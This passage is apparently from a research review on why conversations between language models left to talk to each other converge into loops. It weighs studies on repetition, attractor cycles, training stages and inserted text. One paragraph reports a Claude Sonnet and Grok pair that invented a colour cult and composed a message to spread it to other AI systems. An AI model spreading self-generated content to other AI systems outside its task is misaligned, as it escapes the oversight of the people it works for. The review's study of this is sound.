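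One possible reason is that the older messages contained details particular to each run. Without them, the agents may have fallen back on what GPT-4-mini tends to write in response to that prompt. But the experiment used only one model, and its agents still read one another's recent messages, so it doesn't rule out some effect of rereading.

Another experiment left the memory unchanged. It penalised words that would make Llama 3 8B's reply resemble recent messages, as the model chose each word. With the penalty, the average distance from the opening fell from 0.144 to 0.110, and the distance between runs fell from 0.214 to 0.108. Changing the model, prompt or temperature, or inserting text, did not reliably broaden the conversations either.

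The researchers also looked for signs of self-reinforcement in the transcripts. They listed the most common and the rarest words from the first 40 rounds and checked how many were still in use at round 200. About 92% of the common words were, but only 17% of the rare ones. They compare this loss of rare words to model collapse.

However, rare words are absent from most short stretches of any text. If a word appears once in the first 40 rounds and continues to appear at that average rate, the chance of finding it in any particular 10 rounds is 1 − e^(−10/40), or about 22%, which isn't far above the 17% observed. The vocabulary was also growing, so other rare words were replacing those that disappeared.

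The evidence from inside a model concerns *attention heads*, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. Some of these, called *induction heads*, find an earlier use of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely. If "possibility" has usually followed "infinite", for example, an induction head will make "possibility" more likely the next time "infinite" appears.

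The researchers replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 places where a word recurred. In 61% of them, the model's top prediction for the next word was the one that had most often followed the recurring word earlier. The strongest induction heads also drew on such earlier text slightly more as the conversations went on.

Phrases could plausibly become entrenched this way. But the researchers first identified the heads by their response to repeated strings of random tokens, so the heads evidently respond to any repetition, no matter who wrote the text. The analysis also covered repetition within single rounds, whereas the conversations narrowed over hundreds of rounds. Nobody switched the heads off to see whether the conversations would broaden.

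A test with file compression better supports the rereading explanation. Compression programs store repeated text in less space, so they can measure how predictable an interval is from earlier text. Later intervals compressed better than early ones when the program had already processed the run's history. That could reflect a model's fixed style, so Kong and colleagues also tried histories from other runs of the same model. A run's own history helped more, and its advantage grew slightly over time, so later text draws increasingly on the history of its own conversation. The test doesn't show whether this reduces the range of topics, and the memory experiment suggests that a run's own history can also help keep it different from other runs.

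### Two base models and 50 openings

The conversations so far were all between models trained as assistants. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between two base models, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 2 13B, which were given no instructions. The conversations started from 50 opening sentences, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o. Each conversation ran for 25 exchanges, or 50 messages.

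By the researchers' own reading of the transcripts, 35 of the 50 conversations ended in repetition. One began with a remark about something odd in train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of places the writer likes to go, including the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and the local library. Some conversations began to repeat themselves early and others only near the end.

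These models had no training as assistants, so a repetition loop does not require a trained character or a habit of agreeing with users. It also does not require two copies of the same model.

The 15 exceptions don't refute the claim that isolation is sufficient for convergence, because those conversations might have begun to repeat themselves later. Some wandered far from the opening, occasionally jumping suddenly to computer code or lists of numbers. This resembles the growing incoherence that Cao and colleagues measured in base models, and it suggests that a closed loop can fail by becoming incoherent as well as by becoming repetitive.

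Maiti and colleagues saw repetition with all five kinds of opening, including the news. This doesn't show that news fails to prevent repetition, because each model read only the other's latest message, of at most 50 tokens, and couldn't see the news sentence after the first reply. Seeing so little also makes loops more likely. A model that sees only a fragment of a list about local shops can do little but continue the list, whereas one that sees the whole transcript might return to the train stations. The lack of memory may contribute as much to these loops as the lack of new material.

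### Closed chains without a conversation

Some closed loops involve no conversation. A program gives a model a text, then feeds each output back as the next input. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues did this with three small models in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* and counted the steps until the same text kept returning at regular intervals. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen took a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion parameters, took 21. Mistral 7B took 191 on average. None of the three received outside text after the first input, so the difference must come from the models.

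The figure for Mistral probably overstates its variety, because the count included only identical text. One of its chains began with the question of whether AI would take over the world. By step 119, the model was restating the importance of ethical collaboration, changing little more than "essential" to "vital" from one step to the next.

In another experiment, all three models took turns rewriting a small pool of texts. The pool began with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights and, after hundreds of steps, ended as a discussion of faulty web-page code. No outside text had entered, so a closed loop can change its subject completely and still get stuck. The pools also lost their other languages and converged on English because a single model, TinyDolphin, always replied in English.

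Repeated paraphrasing produces a more regular pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two versions. Given a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini switched between "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" and "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

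The researchers scored this two-step repetition as 1 minus the average edit distance (the share of the text that has to change) between each version and the one two steps earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The pattern persisted when they switched between four models or raised the temperature. When they also showed GPT-4o-mini the previous version and required something different from both, it still repeated itself, but in a three-step cycle.

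They also altered 5% of the text at random after every round, which amounts to steadily adding meaningless outside input. This weakened the cycle but didn't end it. In the paragraphs they used for this test, the score fell from 0.77 without changes to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms and 0.62 when they swapped words around.

But a paraphrase has to keep the original's meaning, so these chains could never have changed the subject. The procedure also favoured repetition, because at each step the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycles became weaker. The experiment is good evidence that models prefer certain phrasings, but weak evidence about free conversation.

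Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, varied the freedom of the task. They passed 20 human texts along chains of 50 steps, five times each, with six models. At each step a fresh instance saw only the latest text and one of three instructions: to rephrase it, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers then measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text had become, and fitted a line to the results:

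final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1, differences between the starting texts remain at the end of the chains. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, I, wherever it began. For example, if toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an I of 0.02 and an s of 0.1, texts that start at 0.1 and 0.9 would end at 0.03 and 0.11. Because the starting texts differ, this method can test for a shared endpoint, but it covers only single properties of a text, not its subject.

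Attraction was stronger under looser instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. All the chains were equally closed to outside input, so isolation alone can't explain these differences. The result also suggests that by giving their agents almost complete freedom, Kong and colleagues chose conditions in which a model's own tendencies have the most influence.

Chains that alternate between pictures and words also reach shared endpoints. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau had one model draw a picture from a prompt and another describe the picture, then used the description as the next prompt. The images soon converged on generic scenes however varied the prompts were, according to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026). According to the researchers' abstract, 700 chains of 100 steps each produced just 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

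One of the prompts, given in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), described someone alone in nature who finds an old book with exactly eight pages that tell a story in a forgotten language. A picture can show the book, but it can hardly show the number of pages or that the language is forgotten. Each step therefore loses details, which the next model has to replace with something typical. A conversation that keeps its transcript doesn't lose its opening this way.

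Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the pattern held across four image generators and four describing models. In longer chains of up to 1,000 steps, the images became stable after about 100, but some switched suddenly to a different generic motif several hundred steps later. Nothing from outside caused the switch, so a change of subject after a long stable period does not prove that there was new input. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". If so, training determines which motifs the chains end on, and the closed loop only provides enough steps to reach them.

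## Same isolation, different models, different endpoints

The image chains suggest that training determines where a closed loop ends up. Conversations can test this more directly, because an experimenter can keep the isolation the same and change only the model.

Suppose two instances of one model receive an open-ended prompt and end up exchanging blank messages, while two instances of another model receive the same prompt and end up revising a contract. Neither pair receives any further input, so isolation can't explain the difference. It must come from the models or from random sampling, and if it recurs over many runs, it comes from the models.

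Isolation could still explain why conversations settle at all, even if the model determines where they settle. Kong and colleagues similarly expect closed loops to contract, but each model to have its own endpoint.

Comparing isolated models can't directly test whether a lack of outside input makes their conversations converge, because that also requires conversations with outside input. The comparison can show whether every isolated model's conversations converge, and how soon. If some converge almost at once and others stay varied for a long time, isolation explains less of the convergence.

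### GPT-5.2, Grok and Claude

In February 2026, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan published a catalogue of the endpoints of conversations between two instances of the same model. They gave both instances the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and ran each conversation for 30 turns. For each model, they used five seed prompts that invited the instances to talk about whatever they liked. Each model reached roughly the same endpoint from all five prompts, but the endpoint differed between models.

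When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to itself, it built systems. In one conversation, its instances drafted a "Growth Contract" for someone's career, revised it to version 3.1, and asked each other for personal details that neither had. Eventually one picked engineering as the profession and proposed four projects. GPT-5.2 also got stuck when the seed named a subject. In a conversation seeded with climbing, it ended up repeating a line about how gyms grade their routes.

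xAI's Grok descended into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its instances accused each other of performing honesty, agreed that they had finished, and exchanged several blank messages. Then one pointed out that the silence had become another loop, and they said goodbye again.

The catalogue also includes two instances that kept refining a 15-article governance document, and a farewell that took up 30 to 50% of the turns and shrank from paragraphs to single dashes.

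The researchers had only five conversations per model and classified them by reading. But every model had the same seeds, so the seeds can't explain the difference between a career contract and word salad. Several endpoints are similar in form, consisting of farewells or of text that the models revise endlessly. Isolation might explain this similarity, but so might the requirement to reply at every turn, which was also the same for every model.

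### One model at several stages of training

Models from different companies differ in size, design and training data all at once. OLMo allows a narrower comparison because its developer publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. After learning to predict text, OLMo goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well.

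The same researchers ran their experiment on checkpoints from each stage.

| Stage of training | What the two instances wrote |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 | The same list of policy points, with a growing chain of postscripts |
| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Identical offers of help, repeated word for word from all five seeds |
| Preference training | Varied text, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that moved forward |
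| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed discussions of physics, gene editing and the vampire squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short meditative phrases from four of the five seeds |

The finished models' conversations covered a range of subjects, with no single theme. Some fell into loops in which the instances kept saying goodbye, in new words each time.

The isolation was the same throughout, but the verbatim loops largely disappeared after preference training, and a different kind of repetition emerged later. Training therefore affected whether a conversation reached an endpoint within 30 turns, as well as what that endpoint was about.

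Some of the fine-tuned versions were looping by turn 2, and all of them were by turn 11. Two models can hardly have run out of things to say after two messages, so a shortage of new text probably didn't cause the fastest loops. A likelier cause is that fine-tuning had taught the model to offer help, and each instance answered an offer with another offer. By contrast, a conversation about why no one has detected alien civilisations was still progressing when the run stopped. It might have become repetitive later, but it shows that 30 turns of isolation aren't always enough to cause that.

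The researchers wanted to test their theory that this unusual situation pushes a chat model back into the habits of a base model, which tends to repeat patterns or produce gibberish. If so, loops should weaken as training moves the model further from its base, but they got worse during fine-tuning. The exact sequence of changes could partly be chance, since there were only five conversations per checkpoint.

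### Claude from one generation to the next

Anthropic compared several of its own models on a larger scale for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using variations on the seed "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between instances of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), Opus 4.6 discussed whether the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty (50%).

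These labels somewhat exaggerate the change. The uncertainty in the Mythos Preview conversations was mostly about the model's own experience. One instance opened by asking the other what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. An Opus 4 instance opened similarly, asking what kind of consciousness or experience the other had. Under a broader label such as "the model's inner life", the two models' conversations would look more alike.

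The endings differ more clearly. For Opus 4.1, 32% of conversations ended in runs of celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters, which Anthropic counts as the spiritual bliss state. No conversations ended this way for any model from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57% of conversations, respectively). In 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations, the instances remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to end the conversation. Emoji counts, which don't depend on how the endings are labelled, also differ, averaging 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

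The bliss state, the best-known example of convergence, disappeared from later models even though they were just as isolated. Isolation may have contributed to it, but was not enough to produce it in a differently trained model. The comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible, since each generation differs from the last in many ways.

One pattern continued from one generation of models to the next. Some conversations began with a small task or question that the instances had invented, but they usually abandoned it within a few turns, then tried to end the conversation or drifted into repetition. Anthropic describes this as a lack of direction "in the absence of an external objective", which attributes the pattern more to the lack of a goal than to the lack of outside text. The Mythos Preview conversations suggest that having no way to leave also contributed, because the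 models' inability to stop had become their main subject.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on open-ended self-interactions, so the comparison does not cover those two models.

### Debates on a set topic

Both of these comparisons used seeds that left the subject open, which may let a model's habits shape the conversation more than usual. Ko and Geiping instead assigned a topic and usually a side. When they assigned sides in their self-dialogues, one instance supported a proposal such as free college tuition and the other opposed it. The embeddings of different models' messages started in roughly the same region and moved apart over the 20 turns, and this also happened when no sides were assigned. Selected debates reached similar endpoints when repeated with different random draws.

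A separate model scored the debates for various traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 only 0.12, so isolated models don't all drift into agreeing with each other. Their opinions didn't become steadily more extreme either. When the instances had no assigned side, Grok settled on fairly supportive positions and Haiku on positions slightly below neutral.

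Ko and Geiping conclude that conversations reach regimes "governed more by model identity than by topic". But they first subtract each topic's average embedding, which removes much of the topic's influence.

Their separation score is also weaker evidence than it seems. It takes the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, then divides this by W(A), the average squared distance of the first model's final messages from their own centre. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. However, if μ is the centre of a model's final messages, the score works out as

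S = [W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²] / W(A)

This score is always at least 1, and it equals 2 for two models whose messages have the same centre and the same spread. Only four of the eight models scored above 2, with Gemini Flash the highest at 4.08. For the other four, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a final message was on average closer, in squared distance, to Gemini Flash's final messages than to the model's own. The models' endpoints do have different centres, but they are less distinct than the researchers' term for them, "basins", suggests.

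### Changing the model in longer runs

Kong and colleagues have stronger evidence that models stay distinct. They trained a classifier to recognise five models from the embeddings of messages in 200-round conversations, then tested it on separate conversations of 1,000 rounds. The classifier was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 93% in the first 200 rounds to 99% in the last 200.

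The models did not become harder to tell apart, as we would expect if a lack of input gradually reduced every conversation to the same common ideas. However, the classifier may have relied on style instead of subject, since an embedding reflects both.

The researchers also compared early and late text on scales between opposites such as "warm" and "cold". All four models in this analysis moved from making statements toward asking questions. But GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached while the other three became warmer, and two models moved toward individualism while two moved toward collectivism. The shared move toward questions could be an effect of isolation, but it could also come from training assistants to ask users what they want.

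Kong and colleagues then tested whether a different kind of model would avoid narrowing. They used two community-made models, Cydonia and Noromaid, that refuse fewer requests than most assistants. Neither moved reliably further from its opening than the standard models did. This suggests that training models to refuse harmful requests isn't what keeps conversations near their openings, but the test was loosely controlled, because the researchers compared the two with a pool of different models rather than with versions of Cydonia and Noromaid that had their guardrails intact.

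Steering Llama 3 8B away from agreement did not broaden its conversations either. Doubling the steering strength cut the model's preference for matching answers by 84% but disrupted its fluency, so the researchers used the weaker setting. Agreeableness may therefore still contribute to narrowing in ways this method can't detect.

The diversity training that ended in nonsense is better evidence about where isolated conversations end up. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote six candidate replies, and the training rewarded those that differed from the last two rounds, from the opening rounds and from what the other agents had just written. The training updated the model during the conversation, so each of the three runs produced a different model. One run ended up repeating "next step" in English and Chinese, and another produced fragments about mathematical patterns. The distance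 between runs rose by 0.26, the only reliable increase from any intervention. The three runs were equally isolated and started with the same model, but they reached different endpoints as their training diverged.

### Does a different model count as outside input?

A conversation between two different models still gets no outside input. But Grok was trained differently from Haiku, so its messages may contain things Haiku would never have written. If conversations converge because nothing unfamiliar comes in, pairing different models should reduce convergence.

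A partner can change where a conversation ends. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model's final message moved from its usual endpoint in self-dialogue toward its partner's, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. In all five of Haiku's pairings, the partner moved more than Haiku did, although with Qwen 3.5 the difference was only 0.04. The models paired with Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, and those paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

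Across 17 pairings, the two models' final messages were 24% closer together than their endpoints in self-dialogue. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness is expected, because two speakers in the same debate respond to the same arguments. The final messages also moved away from the line between the two self-dialogue endpoints, by 73 to 89% of that line's length. A mixed pair therefore doesn't simply end at an average of those endpoints, although ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for part of the distance from the line.

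None of this shows that the conversations became more varied. Kong and colleagues tested that by putting GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 together in one group for 200 rounds. Late in the runs, the distance between the group's text and its opening was 0.249, compared with 0.405 for groups made up only of Phi-4, 0.346 for GPT-4-mini and 0.219 for DeepSeek-V3. On this imperfect measure, the mixed group was closer to DeepSeek-V3, the most repetitive of the three, than to the other two. There were only three mixed runs, but nothing in them suggests that combining models broadens a conversation.

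In a conversation that aryaj and colleagues set up between Claude Sonnet and Grok, the models invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and composed a message to spread it to other AI systems. Sonnet eventually warned that they were "iterating on our own outputs" and losing the noise that produces novelty, and Grok agreed. They then repeated "Synchroil rests" to each other. Neither recognising the loop nor having a partner from another company was enough to get them out of it.

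If a different model counts as outside input, these conversations received it at every turn and still converged, as did most of those between Mistral and Llama. That would contradict the claim that isolation is necessary for convergence. One could reasonably reply that large models learn from much the same text, so a message from one adds little new for another. But this changes the explanation, because convergence would then depend on how much a message differs from what the model would have written anyway. A message from a person could just as easily differ too little.

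## Experiments that insert unrelated text, news or random variation

A second model may write too much like the first to count as outside input. Researchers can avoid this problem by interrupting a closed loop with text that the models almost certainly wouldn't have written, then checking whether the conversation broadens and for how long.

### Unrelated passages every 30 rounds

Kong and colleagues ran what seems to be the most direct test. Three instances of GPT-4-mini talked for 200 rounds in the usual "infinite space", and every 30 rounds the program added passages to their prompts that the researchers describe only as "semantically unrelated" to the conversation. They ran the experiment three times.

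The agents' text shifted briefly and then returned to its usual range. Outside the disturbances, its average distance from the first 10 rounds was 0.203, close to the 0.192 measured in the second half of the undisturbed 1,000-round runs. The average distance between runs was 0.302.

An earlier version of the paper shows the size of the shift better. In that version, the researchers inserted five passages, at rounds 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The distance from the opening averaged 0.444 in the disturbed intervals and 0.195 over the ten intervals after the last passage. The agents evidently responded to the passages, but the response soon faded.

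Compared with undisturbed runs of the same model, the insertions raised the distance from the opening by 0.052 (standard error 0.042) and lowered the distance between runs by 0.017 (standard error 0.032), averaged over the whole run. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect on distance from the opening could still be large. Undisturbed GPT-4-mini groups averaged a distance of about 0.12, so an increase of 0.052 would be more than 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.15, so the data are compatible with either a modest fall or a doubling. Part of any increase would come from the brief shifts, since the average includes them.

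Three runs are too few to settle this. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the researchers would have needed roughly 17 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.05. They found a similar problem when they checked how precisely they could measure the distance between runs. For GPT-4-mini, going from three runs to six cut the standard error from 0.046 to 0.028.

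### Why the passages may have faded

The program added the passages to the prompts but never stored them in the agents' memory. Once a passage was no longer in the prompts, only the agents' own remarks about it remained, so it could have a lasting effect only if they kept discussing it. If each passage stayed in the prompts for one round, the agents saw outside text in about 6 of the 200 rounds.

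Nobody asked the agents to use the passages either. If people planning a garden party heard a paragraph about tax law, they might comment on it, but they would probably go back to planning. A forecast of heavy rain would change their plans, even though it would be no newer to them than the tax law. Kong and colleagues tested unrelated passages, so their result is little evidence about the effect of outside text that is relevant to the conversation.

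The result also fits all three versions of the missing-input explanation, because under each a conversation can converge once the outside text is gone. An experimenter would need text that keeps arriving or remains visible to the models to tell these versions apart. Kong and colleagues may be right to recommend continuously renewing such systems with new data, but they tested only brief interruptions.

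*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) measures how much outside text it takes to move a loop from one pattern to another, and notes that earlier research had not done this systematically. It also points out that the model is only part of the loop, because the experimenter decides what happens to each new piece of text.

In a loop where each output replaces the last, an inserted passage is gone after one step unless the model repeats it. In a loop that keeps everything, the passage remains but makes up a shrinking share of the models' input. If three agents each write 200 tokens a round, then after one round a 200-token passage makes up a quarter of the text added from the insertion onward, and after 30 rounds it makes up about 1%. The same passage could therefore have very different effects in two loops that use the same model.

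The paper's subtitle distinguishes "raw switching" from "stochastic floors" and "persistent escape". A loop that changes subject just after an insertion may have done so by chance, since some of the image chains changed subject without one. An experiment therefore needs undisturbed runs to measure how often this happens, and it has to continue long enough to show whether the change lasts.

### Randomness and information

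Besides inserting unrelated passages, which still have meaning, an experimenter can add meaningless variation by making the model's choice of words more random.

Randomness is easy to confuse with information about the world because both make text harder to predict. By the standard measure of information theory, a string of random letters contains more bits than a news report of the same length. But only the report tells the models about events they could not have worked out by talking to each other. Adding random letters therefore shouldn't reduce convergence if models converge because they lack outside information, but it might if they converge only because nothing surprising happens in their conversations.

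Raising the temperature tests whether conversations loop only because the text is too predictable. A model gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and the other 5% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the likely token 95% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it picks that token only about 2% of the time, because each of the many unlikely tokens gains a little probability. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, but a high temperature can still make text incoherent.

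Kong and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.9. They also tried 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2 with four models, two of which behaved very differently at 0 than at 2.

| Change from temperature 0 to 2 | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | About 36 times as many | About 21 times as many |
| Distance from the opening | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 0.03 |
| Distance between runs | 0.45 to 0.02 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

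The conversations at a temperature of 2 used many more words but scored lower on the distance measure, probably because long stretches of nearly random words have similar embeddings. If so, these conversations had no subject at all. The measure also gives a low score to conversations stuck on one subject, so a low score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The less extreme settings are more informative about ordinary conversation, and they show no consistent pattern. At a temperature of 1.2, DeepSeek-V3 moved 0.062 further from its opening than at the standard setting, while Phi-4 stayed 0.080 closer to its own. Neither difference was reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. At a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, the four models' distances from their openings were 0.004 to 0.027 lower than at the standard setting, but none of these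 differences was reliable.

As long as the text still makes sense, choosing words more randomly doesn't seem to broaden a conversation, and choosing them less randomly doesn't seem to narrow it much. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' paraphrase chains, randomly changing 5% of the text in every round weakened the cycles but didn't end them. These results are evidence against the idea that more randomness alone would keep closed loops from converging, but they leave open whether new information would.

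### Steering away from old text

An experimenter can also push the models away from what they have already written, rather than add random variation. Kong and colleagues did this with *avoidance decoding*, the word penalty that left Llama 3 8B's conversations closer to their openings and to one another.

The program chooses each new token from the 5 to 15 most likely candidates, using more candidates when the model's prediction is less certain. Before choosing, it lowers the scores of candidates that would make the reply resemble recent messages. It compares the reply with at most six messages from the previous three rounds, including the agent's own.

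The agents used a wider variety of words, as they did at high temperatures, but the meanings did not become more varied. Only the reduction in the distance between runs was statistically reliable.

The penalty makes a model avoid certain phrases but adds no new material, so the model picks other phrases from the few it was already likely to use. If each run has to avoid the phrases that made it distinctive, the runs may end up using the same common phrases, which would explain why they became more alike. A theme can also return once the messages that contained it are more than three rounds old.

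The researchers tried a similar idea with the agents' memory. The usual program retrieves the older messages that are most relevant to the current conversation, which could keep bringing back the same subject. They replaced it with a program that chooses a more varied selection:

- It reserves 45% of the space for messages up to 4 rounds old, 30% for those from 5 to 15 rounds ago, and 25% for older ones.
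- It leaves out near-duplicates and messages too similar to those it has already chosen.
- It groups the remaining messages by topic and takes one from each group before it fills the rest of the space.
- If it has chosen a message two rounds in a row, it leaves that message out for the next two.

None of the four models moved reliably closer to or further from its opening. The estimated changes ranged from −0.071 for Phi-4 to +0.033 for DeepSeek-V3. The distance between runs fell in all four models, but reliably only in GPT-4-mini (0.193) and GPT-5.6 Luna (0.122).

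A more varied selection of old messages adds no outside input, so the missing-input explanation would predict that it doesn't help. The view that models with no task fall back on their usual habits would predict the same. However, the result counts against the narrower explanation that conversations converge because the program keeps showing the agents the same few messages.

### Reminders of a goal

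Inserted text can have a clear effect even if it contains nothing new. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied reminders in simulated customer-service conversations. One model played a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight, and another system played the agent. The researchers tested whether the customer model would gradually lose track of its goal.

At each turn, the researchers compared the customer model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the difference with *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In some conversations the researchers didn't intervene, and in others they restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

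For most models, the divergence fell immediately after a reminder, by up to 30% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In some cases the drift resumed in later turns.

Dongre and colleagues also estimated the level at which the divergence would settle. If D is the current divergence and ΔD is its change by the next turn, they fitted the line

ΔD = a + bD

When b is negative, the divergence stops changing, on average, at D\* = −a/b. For example, if a is 10.2 and b is −0.5, it settles at 20.4, which was the estimated level for the small Llama model without reminders. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6.

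The researchers interpret this as a shift in the model's equilibrium, but two reminders in a short conversation could lower the estimate without changing where the divergence eventually settles, as with the fading input in the earlier example. Each reminder causes a sudden drop, and the fitted line averages these drops with the turns in which the divergence climbs back. To show a lasting shift, they would have to continue the conversations for many turns after the last reminder.

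They also ran an eight-turn writing task in which a model had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while a user pressed it to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. The model received reminders at turns 3 and 6. In both experiments, the reminder only repeated an instruction the researchers had already set.

Unlike the new but irrelevant passages that Kong and colleagues inserted, these reminders were relevant but contained nothing new. Their effect suggests that relevance can matter even without novelty. However, the two experiments measured different things, and a conversation can keep to a goal without staying varied. For example, a customer who talks only about changing a flight may follow the goal perfectly and still have a very narrow conversation.

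### Retrieved documents and news

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, but these documents may not be a continuous source of outside input, because a model may have written them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which models repeatedly answered questions while their own earlier answers replaced the documents they consulted.

When the simulation replaced documents one at a time, the share of 101 questions on which GPT-5.2 Chat's answers met the paper's definition of collapse rose from 3% to 88%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 2% to 92% of 60 questions. The answers became more similar in meaning and in the people, products or other entities they mentioned. These simulations weren't conversations, but they show that a steady supply of documents doesn't count as outside input if the model wrote them.

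The models also disproportionately cited their own writing when the original documents were still available. Models given news articles in an experiment may likewise draw mainly on what they wrote earlier.

A limited search found no controlled experiment that compared the same conversation between models with and without added news or random articles. Maiti and colleagues used news sentences only to open conversations. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of agents on the social network Moltbook, notes that previous research had shown collapse only in closed settings. Its evidence comes from agents steered by human users, who can change much more than the text the agents receive.

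A controlled experiment would need more than one comparison. If agents that receive a relevant news story every few rounds have a more varied conversation than agents that receive nothing, the cause could be the information in the stories or the interruption. A third group could receive passages of the same length from earlier in its own conversation, which would interrupt it without adding information. The researchers would also need to vary whether the stories stayed in the agents' context and whether the agents were told to discuss them.

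Researchers would also have to decide what counts as preventing convergence. If the agents read about a flood, then an election, then a football match, their messages will cover three subjects, and any measure of topic variety will rise. But the agents might respond to all three with the same reflection on uncertainty and the importance of working together. The news would then have widened the range of topics without stopping the conversations from converging in style.

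## Experiments that supply a topic, role or task

A topic or task set at the start of a conversation changes the rule F that produces each turn, but the outside input u stays empty, so the conversation is still a closed loop. If two models read "talk about climbing" before their first message, the instruction stays in their histories and can keep limiting which replies are suitable, but it adds nothing new after the first reading. A news story that arrives halfway through the conversation gives the models new material that neither of them wrote.

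Some tasks supply more outside input than a topic does. If two models write a program together and a computer runs it, the error messages are outside input because neither model wrote them. If nobody runs the program, the models have only each other's opinion of it, and the task supplies no more outside input than a very detailed topic would.

Giving models a topic, role or task is a way to test the missing-input explanation. If models converge because nothing new arrives, a topic should change what they end up repeating but not stop the repetition. If they instead converge because they fall back on their habits when they have no direction, a good enough instruction might keep a conversation from converging even without new information.

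### Two models talk about climbing

In their catalogue of endpoints, aryaj and colleagues seeded one conversation between two instances of GPT-5.2 with the topic of climbing. The model usually ends up designing systems when it talks to itself. Here, one instance asked the other what kind of climbing it did, at what level, and what it wanted to improve. The other replied that it didn't climb, but could put together a plan if the first answered the same questions.

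The instances then discussed grades, which are gyms' difficulty ratings for their routes, and people who argue that a V5 in one gym is only a V3 in another. They drafted a reply for someone to use in such an argument, adapted it for strangers, and agreed that it worked. After that, they repeatedly sent each other the finished reply, and later a shorter version.

The conversation was still about climbing gyms when it ended, but the topic only changed what the instances repeated. They had turned an open topic into a small writing task and completed it. They still had to reply, so they kept repeating the result.

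The researchers then wrote a system instruction that banned GPT-5.2's usual habits. Its nine prohibitions included designing frameworks, numbering versions, writing code and discussing how AI systems think, and it ended by asking for the kind of natural conversation a person would have. With an open-ended seed, this worked for a while, and the instances talked about people whose days are full but feel interchangeable. GPT-5.2 then drifted back to designing procedures, in plainer language, even though the instruction was in its context at every turn. By turn 22, one instance was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could prescribe a ten-minute exercise. The last message was a set of rules for writing a first paragraph, including which hedging words to leave out.

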